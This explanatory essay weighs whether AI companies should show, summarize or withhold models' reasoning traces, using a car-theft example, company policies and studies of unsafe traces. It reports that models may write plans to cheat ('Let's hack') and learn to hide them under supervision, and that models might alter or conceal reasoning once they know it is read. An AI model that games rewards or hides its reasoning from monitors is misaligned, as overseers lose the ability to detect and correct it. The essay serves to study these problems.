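# Should AI companies show, summarize or withhold a model's reasoning when it may contain hazardous information?

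## What is a reasoning trace, and what does it mean to disclose one?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought. Companies that run such models can show users the whole trace, cut parts of it, replace it with a summary or withhold it. Each option has drawbacks, because a trace can contain dangerous details that the answer leaves out, but it is also one of the best records of what the model was doing.

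The technique started as a way to phrase prompts. The essay *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* recounts that in 2022, researchers at Google Brain and the University of Tokyo found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question improved scores on mathematics benchmarks by as much as 340 percent. OpenAI then trained its o1 model, introduced in September 2024, to reason step by step, and other developers followed.

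### From question to answer

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and computes each new token from all the text so far. It can therefore build on reasoning steps it has already written. OpenAI's developer guide says a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. Newer models also reason, run a search or some code, and then reason about the result, so on a long task the trace is spread throughout the work instead of all coming at the start.

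A model outputs its reasoning trace and answer as a single run of text, with markers separating them. The August 2026 blog post *what is reasoning* shows how this works in gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI, which anyone can download and run. The model writes a marker that opens an "analysis" channel, then its working, then a marker that opens the "final" channel, then the answer. Ordinary software uses the markers to split the text into two streams, so the company can send one to the user and do something else with the other.

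Suppose someone asks a model how to protect the family's cars from theft. The model's trace first covers how thieves steal cars. It notes that they can relay a keyless fob's signal from the hallway to the driveway, and it lists several older cars built without an immobilizer. The model then considers whether the user might be planning a theft, decides that this is unlikely, and turns to remedies. Its answer recommends a signal-blocking pouch for the fob, a steering lock, a tracker and a well-lit parking space. The list of vulnerable cars appears only in the trace. Thinking about how thieves work is appropriate here, because the advice would be worse without it.

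Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, looked for this kind of gap in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, and in a smaller model trained on its reasoning. They gave the models harmful requests and judged the trace and the answer separately, by the same criteria. Two patterns stood out. Sometimes the model worked out harmful content and concluded only at the end that it should refuse, so the harmful content appeared only in the trace. In other cases it identified the problem early and turned to something legitimate, mentioning general information along the way. For example, when asked how to get reworded articles past plagiarism checkers, it went over honest ways to paraphrase. Zhou and colleagues considered the late refusals more serious. The car-theft trace is closer to the plagiarism case, but milder, because the question was innocent from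 the start.

Developers often hold the trace to a looser standard than the answer. One reason is that a model may write part of the trace before it has decided whether to answer. Zhou and colleagues observed that R1 usually settles whether to refuse while it is still reasoning. Developers also want a candid record, and fear that punishing a model for what it writes in the trace would change what it writes without changing how it behaves. OpenAI reports in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it put no direct training pressure on the traces of either model. It warns that the traces can therefore include invented content and language that falls outside its safety policies, and it tells developers not to show them to users without first filtering, moderating or summarizing them.

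### What the car owner would see

| What the company releases | What reaches the person who asked |
|---|---|
| Raw trace | The relay method, the named models without immobilizers, the passing suspicion about the user, the weighing of remedies, then the answer |
| Redacted trace | The same text with gaps where the list of models and perhaps the relay method stood, then the answer |
| Summary | A few sentences to the effect that the model reviewed common methods of theft, including weaknesses in keyless entry, and chose measures to suit a household; then the answer |
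| Nothing | The four recommendations, after a pause |

With the raw trace, the owner can catch a mistake, such as a wrong guess about which cars the family drives. Redaction keeps the rest of the wording and the order of the steps, so the owner could probably still catch it. A summary is a new text, usually written by a second model, and it may leave out the wrong guess.

A company that withholds the text of the reasoning may still disclose its length. According to OpenAI's guide, its API does not return the reasoning text, but it reports how many reasoning tokens each response used, and customers pay for them at the output rate. A developer can therefore learn that the model used two thousand tokens to reason about car theft, but can't read them.

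A provider can also return the reasoning in encrypted form, which looks to the reader the same as showing nothing. OpenAI does this when a customer chooses not to have it store the conversation. The customer's software sends the encrypted block back with the next request, so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. Because the customer holds the trace, keeping it secret depends on the encryption and on how the provider's own models handle the block.

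### Hidden from whom?

A company can choose different options for different audiences. The end user is the car owner, who wants to know whether the advice is any good. A paying developer might be an insurer whose app passes car owners' questions to the model. The insurer receives whatever the provider's interface returns and decides what its customers see. If the insurer runs an open-weight model, it has the whole trace, and the advice about filtering in the gpt-oss model card is meant for firms in that position.

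Outside evaluators (academics, testing firms and public bodies) want to find out how a model behaves across thousands of tasks, so one car-theft trace matters to them only as a data point. Some governments run their own testing bodies, but a regulator may also need to reconstruct a particular incident months later. The public is another audience, and it includes competitors and car thieves. Anyone can open an account for a consumer product, so whatever a company shows to all its users is in effect public.

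*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* cites these differences to argue for graduated access. Businesses that use models in critical applications would get full traces, safety researchers would get enough data to test their methods, and regulators would get decision processes they can audit. The proposal assumes that a company can tell these audiences apart and that what it gives to one does not leak to another.

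When people call a trace hidden, they usually mean hidden from customers, and the developer's own monitoring systems may still read all of it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, describes the usual set-up in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). One AI model reviews another's actions, along with the reasoning text in which the second model plans them, to stop an agent before it does harm.

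How well this works depends on monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as the degree to which an overseer can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. Traces are a large part of that evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring them can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Pachocki (2026), also at OpenAI, writes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that monitorability is a core pillar of the company's safety cases, the structured arguments it uses to justify going ahead with a system, and that it has so far relied partly on traces to achieve it. Withholding a trace from the car owner therefore doesn't weaken OpenAI's own oversight, but it leaves outsiders with less evidence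 for checking that oversight.

### Information hazards and uplift

The usual term for the danger in publishing a trace is "information hazard", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined in *Information Hazards* as a risk arising from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition covers only true information, which excludes a good deal of what traces contain, since models invent things in their reasoning. For example, if the car-theft trace names a car that in fact has an immobilizer, a thief who relies on it will fail. Because the definition includes potential spread, a trace that the company has stored and shown to nobody still carries some hazard, since it may get out.

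Bostrom classified information hazards by how the information is communicated. A data hazard is specific information that could be used to cause harm, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous because someone capable could work out the details. An attention hazard arises when someone points out an especially effective way to do harm, even one already in the open literature, because this narrows the search for a person who would otherwise have a vast number of possibilities to consider.

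The disclosure options affect these forms differently. In the car example, the list of models is data, and both redaction and a summary would remove it. The thought that a thief can abuse a fob's signal is an idea, and it remains in the summary. Even the answer implies it, because a signal-blocking pouch would otherwise have little point. Redaction could also draw more attention to the hazardous information. Bostrom warned that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden idea is valuable, and a gap in a paragraph on car theft shows the adversary where to look.

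None of this establishes how large the danger is. Bostrom said his catalogue was not meant to determine how common or serious the harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. People who assess AI risks think about the size of the danger in terms of uplift, which is how much a piece of information adds to what a would-be attacker could already do with other sources. For a reasoning trace, uplift is roughly the attacker's chance of success with the trace minus the chance without it. A professional car thief gets almost no uplift from reading about relay theft, but a teenager with no experience might get a little from a list of which cars on the street are easiest to take.

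Uplift is harder to measure than harmful-looking content. Zhou and colleagues scored the harmfulness of unsafe responses by how helpful they were to the malicious request. This comes closer to measuring uplift than counting unsafe responses does, but it leaves out the comparison with a search engine or a library. If the baseline for that comparison is everything ever published, known facts give zero uplift by definition and attention hazards are not counted. A fairer baseline is what this attacker would actually have found without the model in the time available.

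### Other things a trace gives away

Bostrom's definition is broad, and the types of hazard he listed include trade secrets and embarrassment. Arguments about hazardous content in traces concern only information that could help someone seriously harm other people. A trace can also expose three other things, which are worth separating because they call for different remedies.

Private data is the most straightforward case. If the car owner pasted in an insurance letter, the trace may repeat the address and policy number. In *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) reports that a research team recovered 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords or access keys, from 315,320 blocks of reasoning in public repositories. That is fewer than two items per thousand blocks, but a single working credential can be enough to cause a breach.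 Redaction suits this problem well because addresses and keys are short strings that software can find and delete.

Cutting hazardous details from a trace does much less to protect the developer's know-how. Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs or reasoning of another to copy its abilities. A trace is valuable for this because it shows how the model moves from step to step, so a car-theft trace without the list of vulnerable car models would serve a competitor nearly as well as the full one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, describes traces as a prime target for copying. It adds that whoever copies a model's abilities may not copy its safeguards, which would produce a capable model with weaker protection against misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) says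 that extracted reasoning can reveal information withheld from the answer and help others reproduce the model's capabilities.

Embarrassing text mainly harms the company. A passing suggestion in the trace that the car owner was a thief would not help a criminal, but the owner might well take offence and post a screenshot. Invented facts and crude language, which the gpt-oss model card mentions as risks, also belong in this category, unless an invented fact happens to be true and useful to an attacker. Withholding the raw trace hides all of this along with the private data, the know-how and anything hazardous, so an outsider cannot tell from the withholding alone which of them the company was worried about.

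## What do AI companies show today, and what reasons do they give?

In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold the raw reasoning trace from their customers but offer developers a summary on request. But in early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek began showing its model's whole trace, Anthropic did nearly the same a month later, and Google let people read Gemini's raw reasoning until that May. The companies' reasons have also changed, and hazardous information played a smaller part in them than one might expect.

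### Policies since 2024

OpenAI introduced o1 on September 12, 2024, and hid its reasoning traces from the start. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), shows o1-preview's reasoning on several difficult problems, but customers could not read the model's reasoning about their own requests.

OpenAI's argument for hiding its models' raw reasoning starts with monitoring. The company hoped to read reasoning traces for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating the user. This works only if the traces faithfully reflect the model's thinking, so OpenAI decided not to train them to follow its content policies or suit users' preferences. Traces without that training may contain things a company would rather not publish, and OpenAI did "not want to make an unaligned chain of thought directly visible to users". It said it had also weighed user experience and competitive advantage,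 but it did not rank these factors.

OpenAI's stated reasons for withholding o1's raw reasoning did not include dangerous information. The closest term it used was "unaligned", which could cover instructions for a weapon, but also rudeness, invented facts or passing suspicion of the user. OpenAI conceded that its decision had disadvantages. It tried to make up for them by training o1 to repeat useful ideas from its reasoning in its answer, and by showing users a model-written summary.

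Some readers noticed a tension in OpenAI's announcement. The company said it could not train policy compliance onto the trace, yet it also described teaching the model its safety rules and how to reason about them. It reported that o1-preview responded safely to 93.4 percent of jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model past its rules) and other hard cases, compared with 71.4 percent for the older GPT-4o. The two statements about training are compatible if OpenAI taught the model which rules to consider but never penalized a trace for breaking them. Even so, such teaching must affect what a model writes while it reasons, so training probably shaped the traces more than the case for hiding them implies.

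Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek showed the model's full reasoning trace when it released R1 on January 20, 2025. The trace was visible both in DeepSeek's app and through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call the model. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, and its licence lets anyone train other models on R1's output.

Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, told users on Reddit at the end of January that the company would soon show much more of its models' reasoning, but that showing all of it would let competitors distill the models. In February OpenAI lengthened the summaries for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. It told TechCrunch that the model now reviewed the raw trace, removed unsafe content and simplified complex ideas before the user saw anything. When xAI launched Grok 3 the same month, its owner Elon Musk said that the Grok app displayed the model's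 reasoning but obscured part of it, also to prevent distillation.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24, 2025, it chose to show the model's raw reasoning trace. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) gives three reasons. Seeing the reasoning makes it easier for users to understand and check the model's answers. Anthropic's alignment researchers had used contradictions between a model's reasoning and its statements to spot possible deception. People also found the traces fascinating, including staff physicists and mathematicians who recognized their own way of working through a hard problem.

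The same announcement also describes drawbacks of showing the reasoning. Anthropic had not applied its usual character training to the trace, so the text could seem detached, and some users would find its wrong turns and half-formed ideas frustrating. The company also doubted that traces were faithful, because its research suggested that models very often base decisions on factors they never mention. Reading the traces of current models therefore could not support strong claims about their safety. Malicious users might also study the traces to devise better jailbreaks. Anthropic raised another concern that it called much more speculative, which was that a model that learned during training that its thoughts would be displayed might start to think differently or hide some of them.

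Anthropic had a separate policy for hazardous content. It explained that the reasoning trace might, in rare cases, include potentially harmful material on subjects such as child safety, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. The model could still write this material, because it might need it to reach a harmless answer, but Anthropic would encrypt the relevant part and show the user a notice that the rest of the thought process was unavailable for that response. Anthropic meant to do this seldom, and only where the potential for harm was high. No other large developer has described a policy that separates hazard as clearly from the other reasons for withholding reasoning. The result resembles the redacted trace in the car-theft example, except that the notice refers to "the rest" of the reasoning, which suggests that the user loses everything after the cut and not only the dangerous lines.

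Anthropic called the visible trace a research preview and promised to reconsider it for later models. Within three months, when it launched Claude 4 in May 2025, it began using a smaller model to condense long traces. It gave length as the reason, saying that only about 5 percent of traces needed condensing and the rest were short enough to show in full. Google replaced Gemini's raw thoughts with summaries the same month, which annoyed developers who had been using the raw thoughts to find faults in their prompts.

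For a time, Anthropic's rules differed by model. Anthropic told developers that Claude Sonnet 3.7 would still return its full reasoning, while Claude 4 returned summaries. Anyone who needed the full text from Claude 4 "in rare cases" could contact the sales team. Amazon resells Claude through its cloud business, AWS, and AWS's *Extended thinking* similarly directed customers who wanted the full text to their account team. This was a modest form of tiered access, in which sales staff decided who could see the full reasoning.

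OpenAI released reasoning traces of its own in August 2025, with the open-weight gpt-oss models. In *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer asked why the API specification had a field for reasoning text when OpenAI's reasoning models supplied only summaries. The field was for gpt-oss. The model card advised developers to filter, moderate or summarize these traces before showing them to users, but OpenAI had no way to make them do so. The screening that OpenAI does for its closed models is therefore left to whoever builds an app with an open one, whether a large bank or a student.

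Anthropic began showing less reasoning in 2026. According to its *Building with extended thinking*, the API stopped returning reasoning text by default with Claude Mythos Preview, and developers who want a summary have to request it. The Claude models that followed have the same default.

### What customers can see in late 2026

The companies' developer documentation describes their current practice. The Anthropic entry covers Claude 5 and later models, and the OpenAI entry covers the model line that includes GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's guide uses Gemini 3.5 Flash in its examples.

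| Provider | What the API returns by default | What a developer can ask for | Raw trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The answer and a count of reasoning tokens, plus encrypted reasoning if OpenAI does not store the conversation | A summary, in some cases only after OpenAI has verified the organization | Not available |
| Anthropic | The answer and an empty reasoning block with an encrypted copy attached | A summary, or only brief progress notes between steps | No setting returns it |
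| Google | The answer and an encrypted signature | A summary | Replaced by the summary |
| Open-weight models such as gpt-oss and DeepSeek-R1 | Depends on the software that runs the model | Anything the model wrote | Available to whoever runs the model |

If the insurer from the earlier example builds its car-advice app on Claude and keeps the default settings, neither the insurer nor its customers receive any reasoning text. If the insurer requests summaries, it can display, log or discard them.

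According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's current guide, the API by default returns a block with an empty text field and a signature field that holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. This copy serves the same purpose as OpenAI's encrypted reasoning. Anthropic says that leaving out the text makes the answer start to arrive sooner but doesn't lower the cost, because customers pay for every token of the full reasoning whether they receive a summary, an empty block or a few progress notes.

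Recent Claude models can write short progress notes between actions, stating what they have just found and what they will do next. Anthropic distinguishes these notes from reasoning because the model writes them for the person watching. In the guide's example, a model repairing a login fault reports that the code never refreshes an expired token, so it will edit the file to add that step. Developers can display the notes while keeping the reasoning hidden. Users can see from the notes what an agent is doing, but the notes lack the candor that companies value in the raw trace.

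Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement. Each reasoning step always carries an encrypted signature and may also carry a summary, which can be empty if the model did little reasoning. Google says the summaries offer insight into the model's internal reasoning. Any limit on the amount of reasoning applies to the raw thoughts, not the summary, so a developer may pay for a long trace and receive a short summary.

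Summaries of a model's reasoning can contain anything from a complete calculation to a remark about tone. Anthropic's guide includes an example summary for a request to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. It names Euclid's algorithm and gives all three divisions and the result, 21, so a reader could check every step. OpenAI's example is for a request to name the capital of France. The summary is several times as long as the answer and describes the model considering a hint of the city's charm, then deciding to be brief. Both examples are illustrations from manuals, so they are weak evidence of the typical quality of summaries.

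Neither company lets customers get around these limits by asking the model to recite its reasoning. Anthropic warns that several recent Claude models may refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in an answer, and its API labels these refusals "reasoning_extraction". OpenAI's API discards encrypted reasoning when a customer moves it to a different family of models, a less capable model or another organization. OpenAI calls this one of its safeguards against distillation.

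### How companies screen summaries

Hiding a model's raw reasoning does little to reduce hazard unless the developer also checks the summary that replaces it, because the summary can repeat the dangerous part. According to OpenAI's system card for o1, the company trained the summarizing model not to produce content that its policies forbid. It then ran an automated test for cases where the summary contained such content but the answer did not, and found them in 0.06 percent of responses.

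That is a low rate, and it is sensible to test how much risk the company adds by showing a summary as well as an answer. But policy categories are broad, so the six cases might be insults or recipes for poison, and the percentage would be the same. The test also counts policy violations and does not measure uplift. A summary of the car-theft trace that mentioned weaknesses in keyless entry would presumably pass, although that phrase might tell a novice what to search for. The figure is two years old, and OpenAI has since changed both its models and its summaries.

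Even at a rate of six in ten thousand, a service that showed a million summaries a day would display about 600 with disallowed content that the answer left out. Whether that matters depends on who sees them. Most would presumably reach people with no harmful purpose, but someone trying to extract a particular piece of information could send the same request many times.

Anthropic uses a different model to summarize the reasoning, and the model that did the reasoning never receives the summary. The company can therefore tighten the summarizer's instructions without putting any training pressure on the reasoning model, which helps if it wants the underlying trace to stay candid. However, the summary then depends on instructions the customer cannot see. AWS cautions that the summarizer's prompt may change, so summaries of similar traces written a month apart may differ only because the prompt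 changed.

Some of the selective encryption from 2025 remains in use. The current Claude API can return a "redacted thinking" block when Anthropic has removed part of the reasoning for safety reasons. The block contains only encrypted data and has its own label, so developers can tell a safety redaction from the empty block that every customer gets by default. Outsiders seldom learn even this much about why reasoning is missing. But the label has the drawback that Bostrom described, because a curious user can infer from it that their request touched on something Anthropic considers dangerous.

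### Hazard, monitoring, competition and user experience

The companies' reasons fall into four groups, and they differ in how much hiding they would justify.

Anthropic cited hazard as its reason for encrypting passages about weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI came closer to giving this reason in February 2025, when it described removing unsafe content from o3-mini's reasoning, than it had when it announced o1. By September 2026 it was warning that extracted reasoning could reveal information withheld from the answer. OpenAI also requires some organizations to verify themselves before they can receive summaries from its latest models, "to ensure safe deployment", according to its guide. Anthropic now justifies summaries in general as "preventing misuse" but does not specify which misuse. It could mean extracting weapons information, planning a jailbreak or copying the model, and each would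 require removing different parts of the reasoning.

The risk of jailbreaks also belongs under hazard. An attacker can learn from a trace which consideration led the model to refuse, and so what to change in the next attempt, even if the trace contains no dangerous facts. Encrypting the passages about weapons would leave that information visible, because it is in the model's remarks about the request. A company that took this risk seriously would have to hide a good deal of harmless-looking text.

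In 2024, OpenAI wrote more about monitoring than about any other reason for hiding its models' reasoning traces, and it has repeated this reason since. OpenAI has found that models may state a plan to cheat in their traces, with phrases such as "Let's hack", and that strong direct supervision of the trace can teach them to hide the intention and cheat anyway. The argument is that a company that showed raw traces to the public would come under pressure to make them presentable, and the quickest way to do that is to train the model to write presentable ones. Hiding the traces removes the temptation to train them this way. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra still calls preserving this kind of monitoring a core goal of its research.

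This is a persuasive argument for leaving the trace untrained, but it justifies hiding the trace only if the company could not resist training a trace it showed. Anthropic left out character training for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace and published the trace anyway, with an apology for its tone. OpenAI did the same with gpt-oss and attached a warning. Both cases show that a developer can leave a trace alone and still let people read it, at least for a while and for models of that strength. Anthropic's speculative concern is that models may adjust their reasoning if they learn that an audience reads it, even if no one has rewarded them for doing so. That is a stronger reason to hide the trace to protect monitoring, because it does not depend on what the company is tempted to do. Showing a summary from a separate model would lower the risk, although a model might also learn from public discussion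 that its developer reads the original.

OpenAI included competition in its 2024 list of reasons, and Weil and Musk both cited it in early 2025. The threat of copying is real. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, had tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Of the four reasons, competition justifies hiding the most reasoning, because even a harmless trace about a tax return or a sorting algorithm is worth copying.

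The user experience argument is that traces can be long, repetitive, impersonal and wrong in places, and that a reader may mistake a discarded idea for a conclusion. Leaving out the text also lets the answer begin sooner. These are good reasons to make a short summary, or nothing, the default, but not to withhold the raw trace from a developer who has asked for it and is prepared to read it. For older models such as Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic keeps the first lines of the summary more detailed because that detail is particularly useful for improving prompts. Claude Mythos Preview summarizes the reasoning from the first token, so its users don't get that detail.

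### The charge that the motive is commercial

Critics suspected from the first week that OpenAI was hiding o1's reasoning mainly to protect its lead. In September 2024 the software developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, called it frustrating that customers had to pay for reasoning tokens they could not see. Other commentators thought the decision was probably commercial. They pointed to an apparent contradiction in OpenAI's position, since it would not train the reasoning trace for compliance but had taught the model to reason about its policies. O’Shei (2026) makes a similar complaint in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, arguing that leading labs are coming to treat reasoning as if it were as proprietary as the model's weights, and that they should not. He writes that users pay for the text, and that when an agent is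 working unattended the trace is often the first sign that something has gone wrong.

OpenAI argues that copying is itself a safety problem. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) first explains "why distillation is a safety issue", then discusses protecting exact reasoning traces for the sake of cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) makes a similar argument and, like the Frontier Model Forum, focuses on copies that lack the original's safeguards. On this view, even a nonhazardous trace about writing reliable code is worth hiding, because a rival could use thousands like it to train a model that writes attack software for anyone who asks.

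OpenAI has offered evidence for the central claim that raw reasoning text passes on more ability than a summary does. According to O'Shei, the company trained smaller "student" models on coding and defensive security work, giving some of them exact reasoning traces and others only high-level summaries. After further training, the students with exact traces did better. Ability in this kind of work is plainly dual-use, because the same skill can find flaws to repair or to exploit. The result does not establish that the students became dangerous, or that traces on other subjects carry a comparable risk. It also would not change a critic's mind about motive, since a company concerned only with profits would want the same result.

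In 2024 the argument was about OpenAI's own advantage, but it is now also about the country's. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the public had reason to care about distillation because AI would matter for "national competitiveness", Semafor reported. A government may well find the national argument more persuasive, but it doesn't reduce the company's own interest, and it has little to do with whether a trace contains instructions for a weapon.

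The companies' motives overlap, so we can't tell from their statements which one matters most. The design of their policies is better evidence. If hazard were the only concern, a company could follow Anthropic's 2025 policy, which shows the trace and encrypts the dangerous parts. If the only concern were monitoring, the company would need to keep and read traces and avoid applying training pressure to them, but it could still choose who else may read them. A company concerned only with user experience could let users turn the trace on or off. Only competition requires withholding the raw text from ordinary customers on every subject, as the three large providers now do, even when the subject is harmless and the customer wants to see the text. OpenAI's rule of discarding encrypted reasoning that crosses to another organization fits this reading, and OpenAI presents the rule as a defence against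 distillation.

A company worried about hazardous information might reasonably hide all of its models' reasoning if the models had grown more capable and it did not trust its filter. Selective encryption needs a filter that recognizes dangerous passages, and filters miss things. Anthropic adopted selective encryption for a model that it judged to need only its second level of safeguards (ASL-2). In tests on tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, people with the model's help got somewhat further than people using only information available online, but every attempt contained errors that would have made it fail completely. Anthropic also warned in that announcement that its concerns about visible reasoning would be more acute for stronger models, so even if selective encryption was prudent then, it might not be for Claude Fable 5.2. But when Anthropic first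 moved away from showing raw traces, in May 2025, it condensed only about the longest 5 percent, whereas a company alarmed about hazardous information would have chosen which traces to condense by their subject.

Academic work offers another option, which helps distinguish companies' motives. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) starts from the observation that people read a trace for its content, whereas a student model learns from the exact sequence of words. In this method, a small additional model rewrites each trace by removing the passages in which the original model talks to itself and reordering the intermediate conclusions. The rewritten text keeps the information a person needs, and it consistently disrupted the training of student models in the experiments. The method would not remove hazardous information, because the car owner's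 rewritten trace would still list the cars without immobilizers. A company that feared only copying could publish traces in this form and lose much less of what users value. If it also feared releasing hazardous information, it could encrypt the dangerous passages as well.

The public record favors the critics on motive, at least for OpenAI's original decision to hide its models' reasoning. In 2024 OpenAI named competitive advantage as a factor, did not mention hazardous information, and hid the reasoning on every subject. The safety case for hiding reasoning has become stronger since then, because models can do more and other developers have tried to copy their reasoning. But this newer case is mostly about what a rival could build from a large collection of reasoning traces, and only a small part of it is about what a single reader could do with one.

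## How much hazardous information do traces contain that answers leave out?

Estimates of how often a model writes an unsafe trace and then a safe answer range from two in ten thousand prompts to at least one in seven. Most of this spread comes from which prompts the researchers chose and how harmful a text had to be before they called it unsafe. Even the highest estimate doesn't establish that traces would help anyone do harm, because the researchers counted harmful-looking text and did not measure uplift.

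### How often the trace is unsafe and the answer safe

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest of these tests in *Chain of Risk*. They gave about 41,000 prompts to each of 15 reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and several Claude and Gemini models. The prompts came from seven public collections of harmful requests, jailbreaks and unsafe questions from real conversations. Two AI judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, scored each trace and each answer from 1 to 5 on twenty principles, such as preventing physical harm and protecting privacy. A trace or answer counted as unsafe if the judges' average score reached 4 on any principle. The researchers called it a leak when the trace was unsafe but the answer was not.

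Leaks were rare, ranging from 0.02 percent of prompts (about eight) for gpt-oss-20b to 3.05 percent (about 1,250) for DeepMath-Zero-7B, a small open-weight model. The median model leaked on 0.24 percent of prompts, and DeepSeek-R1 on 0.06 percent. Six of the 15 models, including both Claude models, more often had the opposite failure, in which the trace looked harmless but the answer was unsafe.

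The low rate for gpt-oss-20b is a little surprising, because OpenAI put no direct training pressure on its traces. Its traces scored worse than its answers on average, by the second-largest margin of any model, but only by 0.02 points. The content that appeared only in the traces seems to have been mostly mild.

When a weak model writes an unsafe trace, its answer is usually unsafe too. Li, Hou and colleagues also tested three small models on 2,000 further prompts from the same collections. The smallest, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output, wrote 551 unsafe traces and 587 unsafe answers. Its leak rate in the main test was 1.57 percent. An attacker using a model like this has little need for the trace, because the answer already contains harmful material.

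For Claude and Gemini, the judges were probably scoring summaries, because neither Anthropic's nor Google's API normally returned raw traces for the models in the test. If so, the 0.49 percent leak rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the highest among the closed models, applies only to Google's summaries. The raw traces could be worse, as OpenAI's warning about reasoning extracted from its own models suggests.

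Zhou and colleagues found a much larger difference in early 2025, using GPT-4o to judge the safety of traces and answers from DeepSeek-R1 and R1-70b, a smaller model trained on R1's reasoning. They published the percentages of safe traces and safe answers, but not how often an unsafe trace came with a safe answer.

Their percentages still set limits on that share. On jailbreak prompts, 33.2 percent of R1's answers were safe, but only 18.9 percent of its traces were. Even if every safe trace led to a safe answer, at least 14.3 percent of prompts must have produced a safe answer with an unsafe trace. The share also can't exceed 33.2 percent, the total share of safe answers. The last column below gives these limits for all four sets of prompts.

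| Prompts given to DeepSeek-R1 | Safe answers | Safe traces | Trace unsafe, answer safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,694 requests that break laws or company policies | 51.6% | 48.5% | 3.1% to 51.5% |
| 377 requests for help with cyberattacks | 7.4% | 4.8% | 2.6% to 7.4% |
| 500 attempts to misuse a tool that runs code | 49.6% | 38.9% | 10.7% to 49.6% |
| 810 jailbreak prompts | 33.2% | 18.9% | 14.3% to 33.2% |

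For R1-70b, the minimum ranges from 2.1 percent on cyberattacks to 13.4 percent on jailbreaks. The cyberattack figures are low because both models usually complied. More than nine in ten of R1's answers were unsafe, so there were few safe answers that could have followed an unsafe trace.

Although both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, perhaps in different releases, Zhou and colleagues' lowest minimum is more than 40 times the leak rate that Li, Hou and colleagues found. One reason is that Li, Hou and colleagues' larger collection of prompts included many that produced little of concern from any model. Another is that they counted only serious violations, whereas Zhou and colleagues, on the three sets other than jailbreaks, counted a trace as unsafe if it contained even a hint that would help a malicious request.

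A severity threshold suits a decision about hazardous information better than a rule that any hint is unsafe, but the twenty principles in *Chain of Risk* cover much more than information hazards. The judges gave their highest scores overall for misinformation, which is not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense because his definition covers only true information. Discrimination and psychological harm were also prominent. The gap between trace and answer was clearest for legal compliance, which could include anything from forging a passport to avoiding a parking fine. The share of leaks that contained true and dangerous information must therefore be smaller, perhaps much smaller, than the reported rates.

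In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 5,000 cases from 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, 57 percent of which were unsafe. The traces and answers came from two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and two copies of them edited to suppress refusals. Three larger models labelled every trace and answer by majority vote, and people labelled the cases where those models could not quote evidence for their verdict. By these labels, 46 percent of traces and 45 percent of answers were unsafe.

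Wu and colleagues do not report how often an unsafe trace came with a safe answer. The difference between their totals for unsafe traces and unsafe answers implies a minimum of only about one percentage point, but the true share could be much higher. The totals are also a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary models, because half the models tested had lost their ability to refuse. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked how to hide mace from airport security, and the trace described ways to conceal it before the model refused. In another, Qwen3-8B, with its safeguards intact, outlined ways to get around drug detection before refusing.

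Two other collections cannot be used to estimate the share because of how researchers selected the traces. *Reasoning Shield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts for its first comparison of filters. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,018 traces that *Reasoning Shield* had already labelled harmful or partly harmful. Both are more useful for studying what unsafe traces contain and whether software can recognize them.

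### Can the judges be trusted?

Language models produced most of these labels, and style can affect their judgments. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of language models as judges, argues that safety classifiers rely on loose signals such as whether a response contains a refusal. This could distort a comparison of traces with answers in either direction. An answer that politely refuses but includes a useful hint might be labeled "safe", while a blunt trace with the same hint would be labeled "unsafe". But a trace that lists several methods before deciding to refuse might also be labeled "safe".

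The judge's instructions also affect how many leaks it reports. The labelling guide in *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), which covers requests with images as well as text, warns the judge that harmful content may lie within a large amount of harmless content, and that the trace may already have exposed it even if the model goes on to refuse. A judge given this warning will probably catch more real leaks, and perhaps report some false ones.

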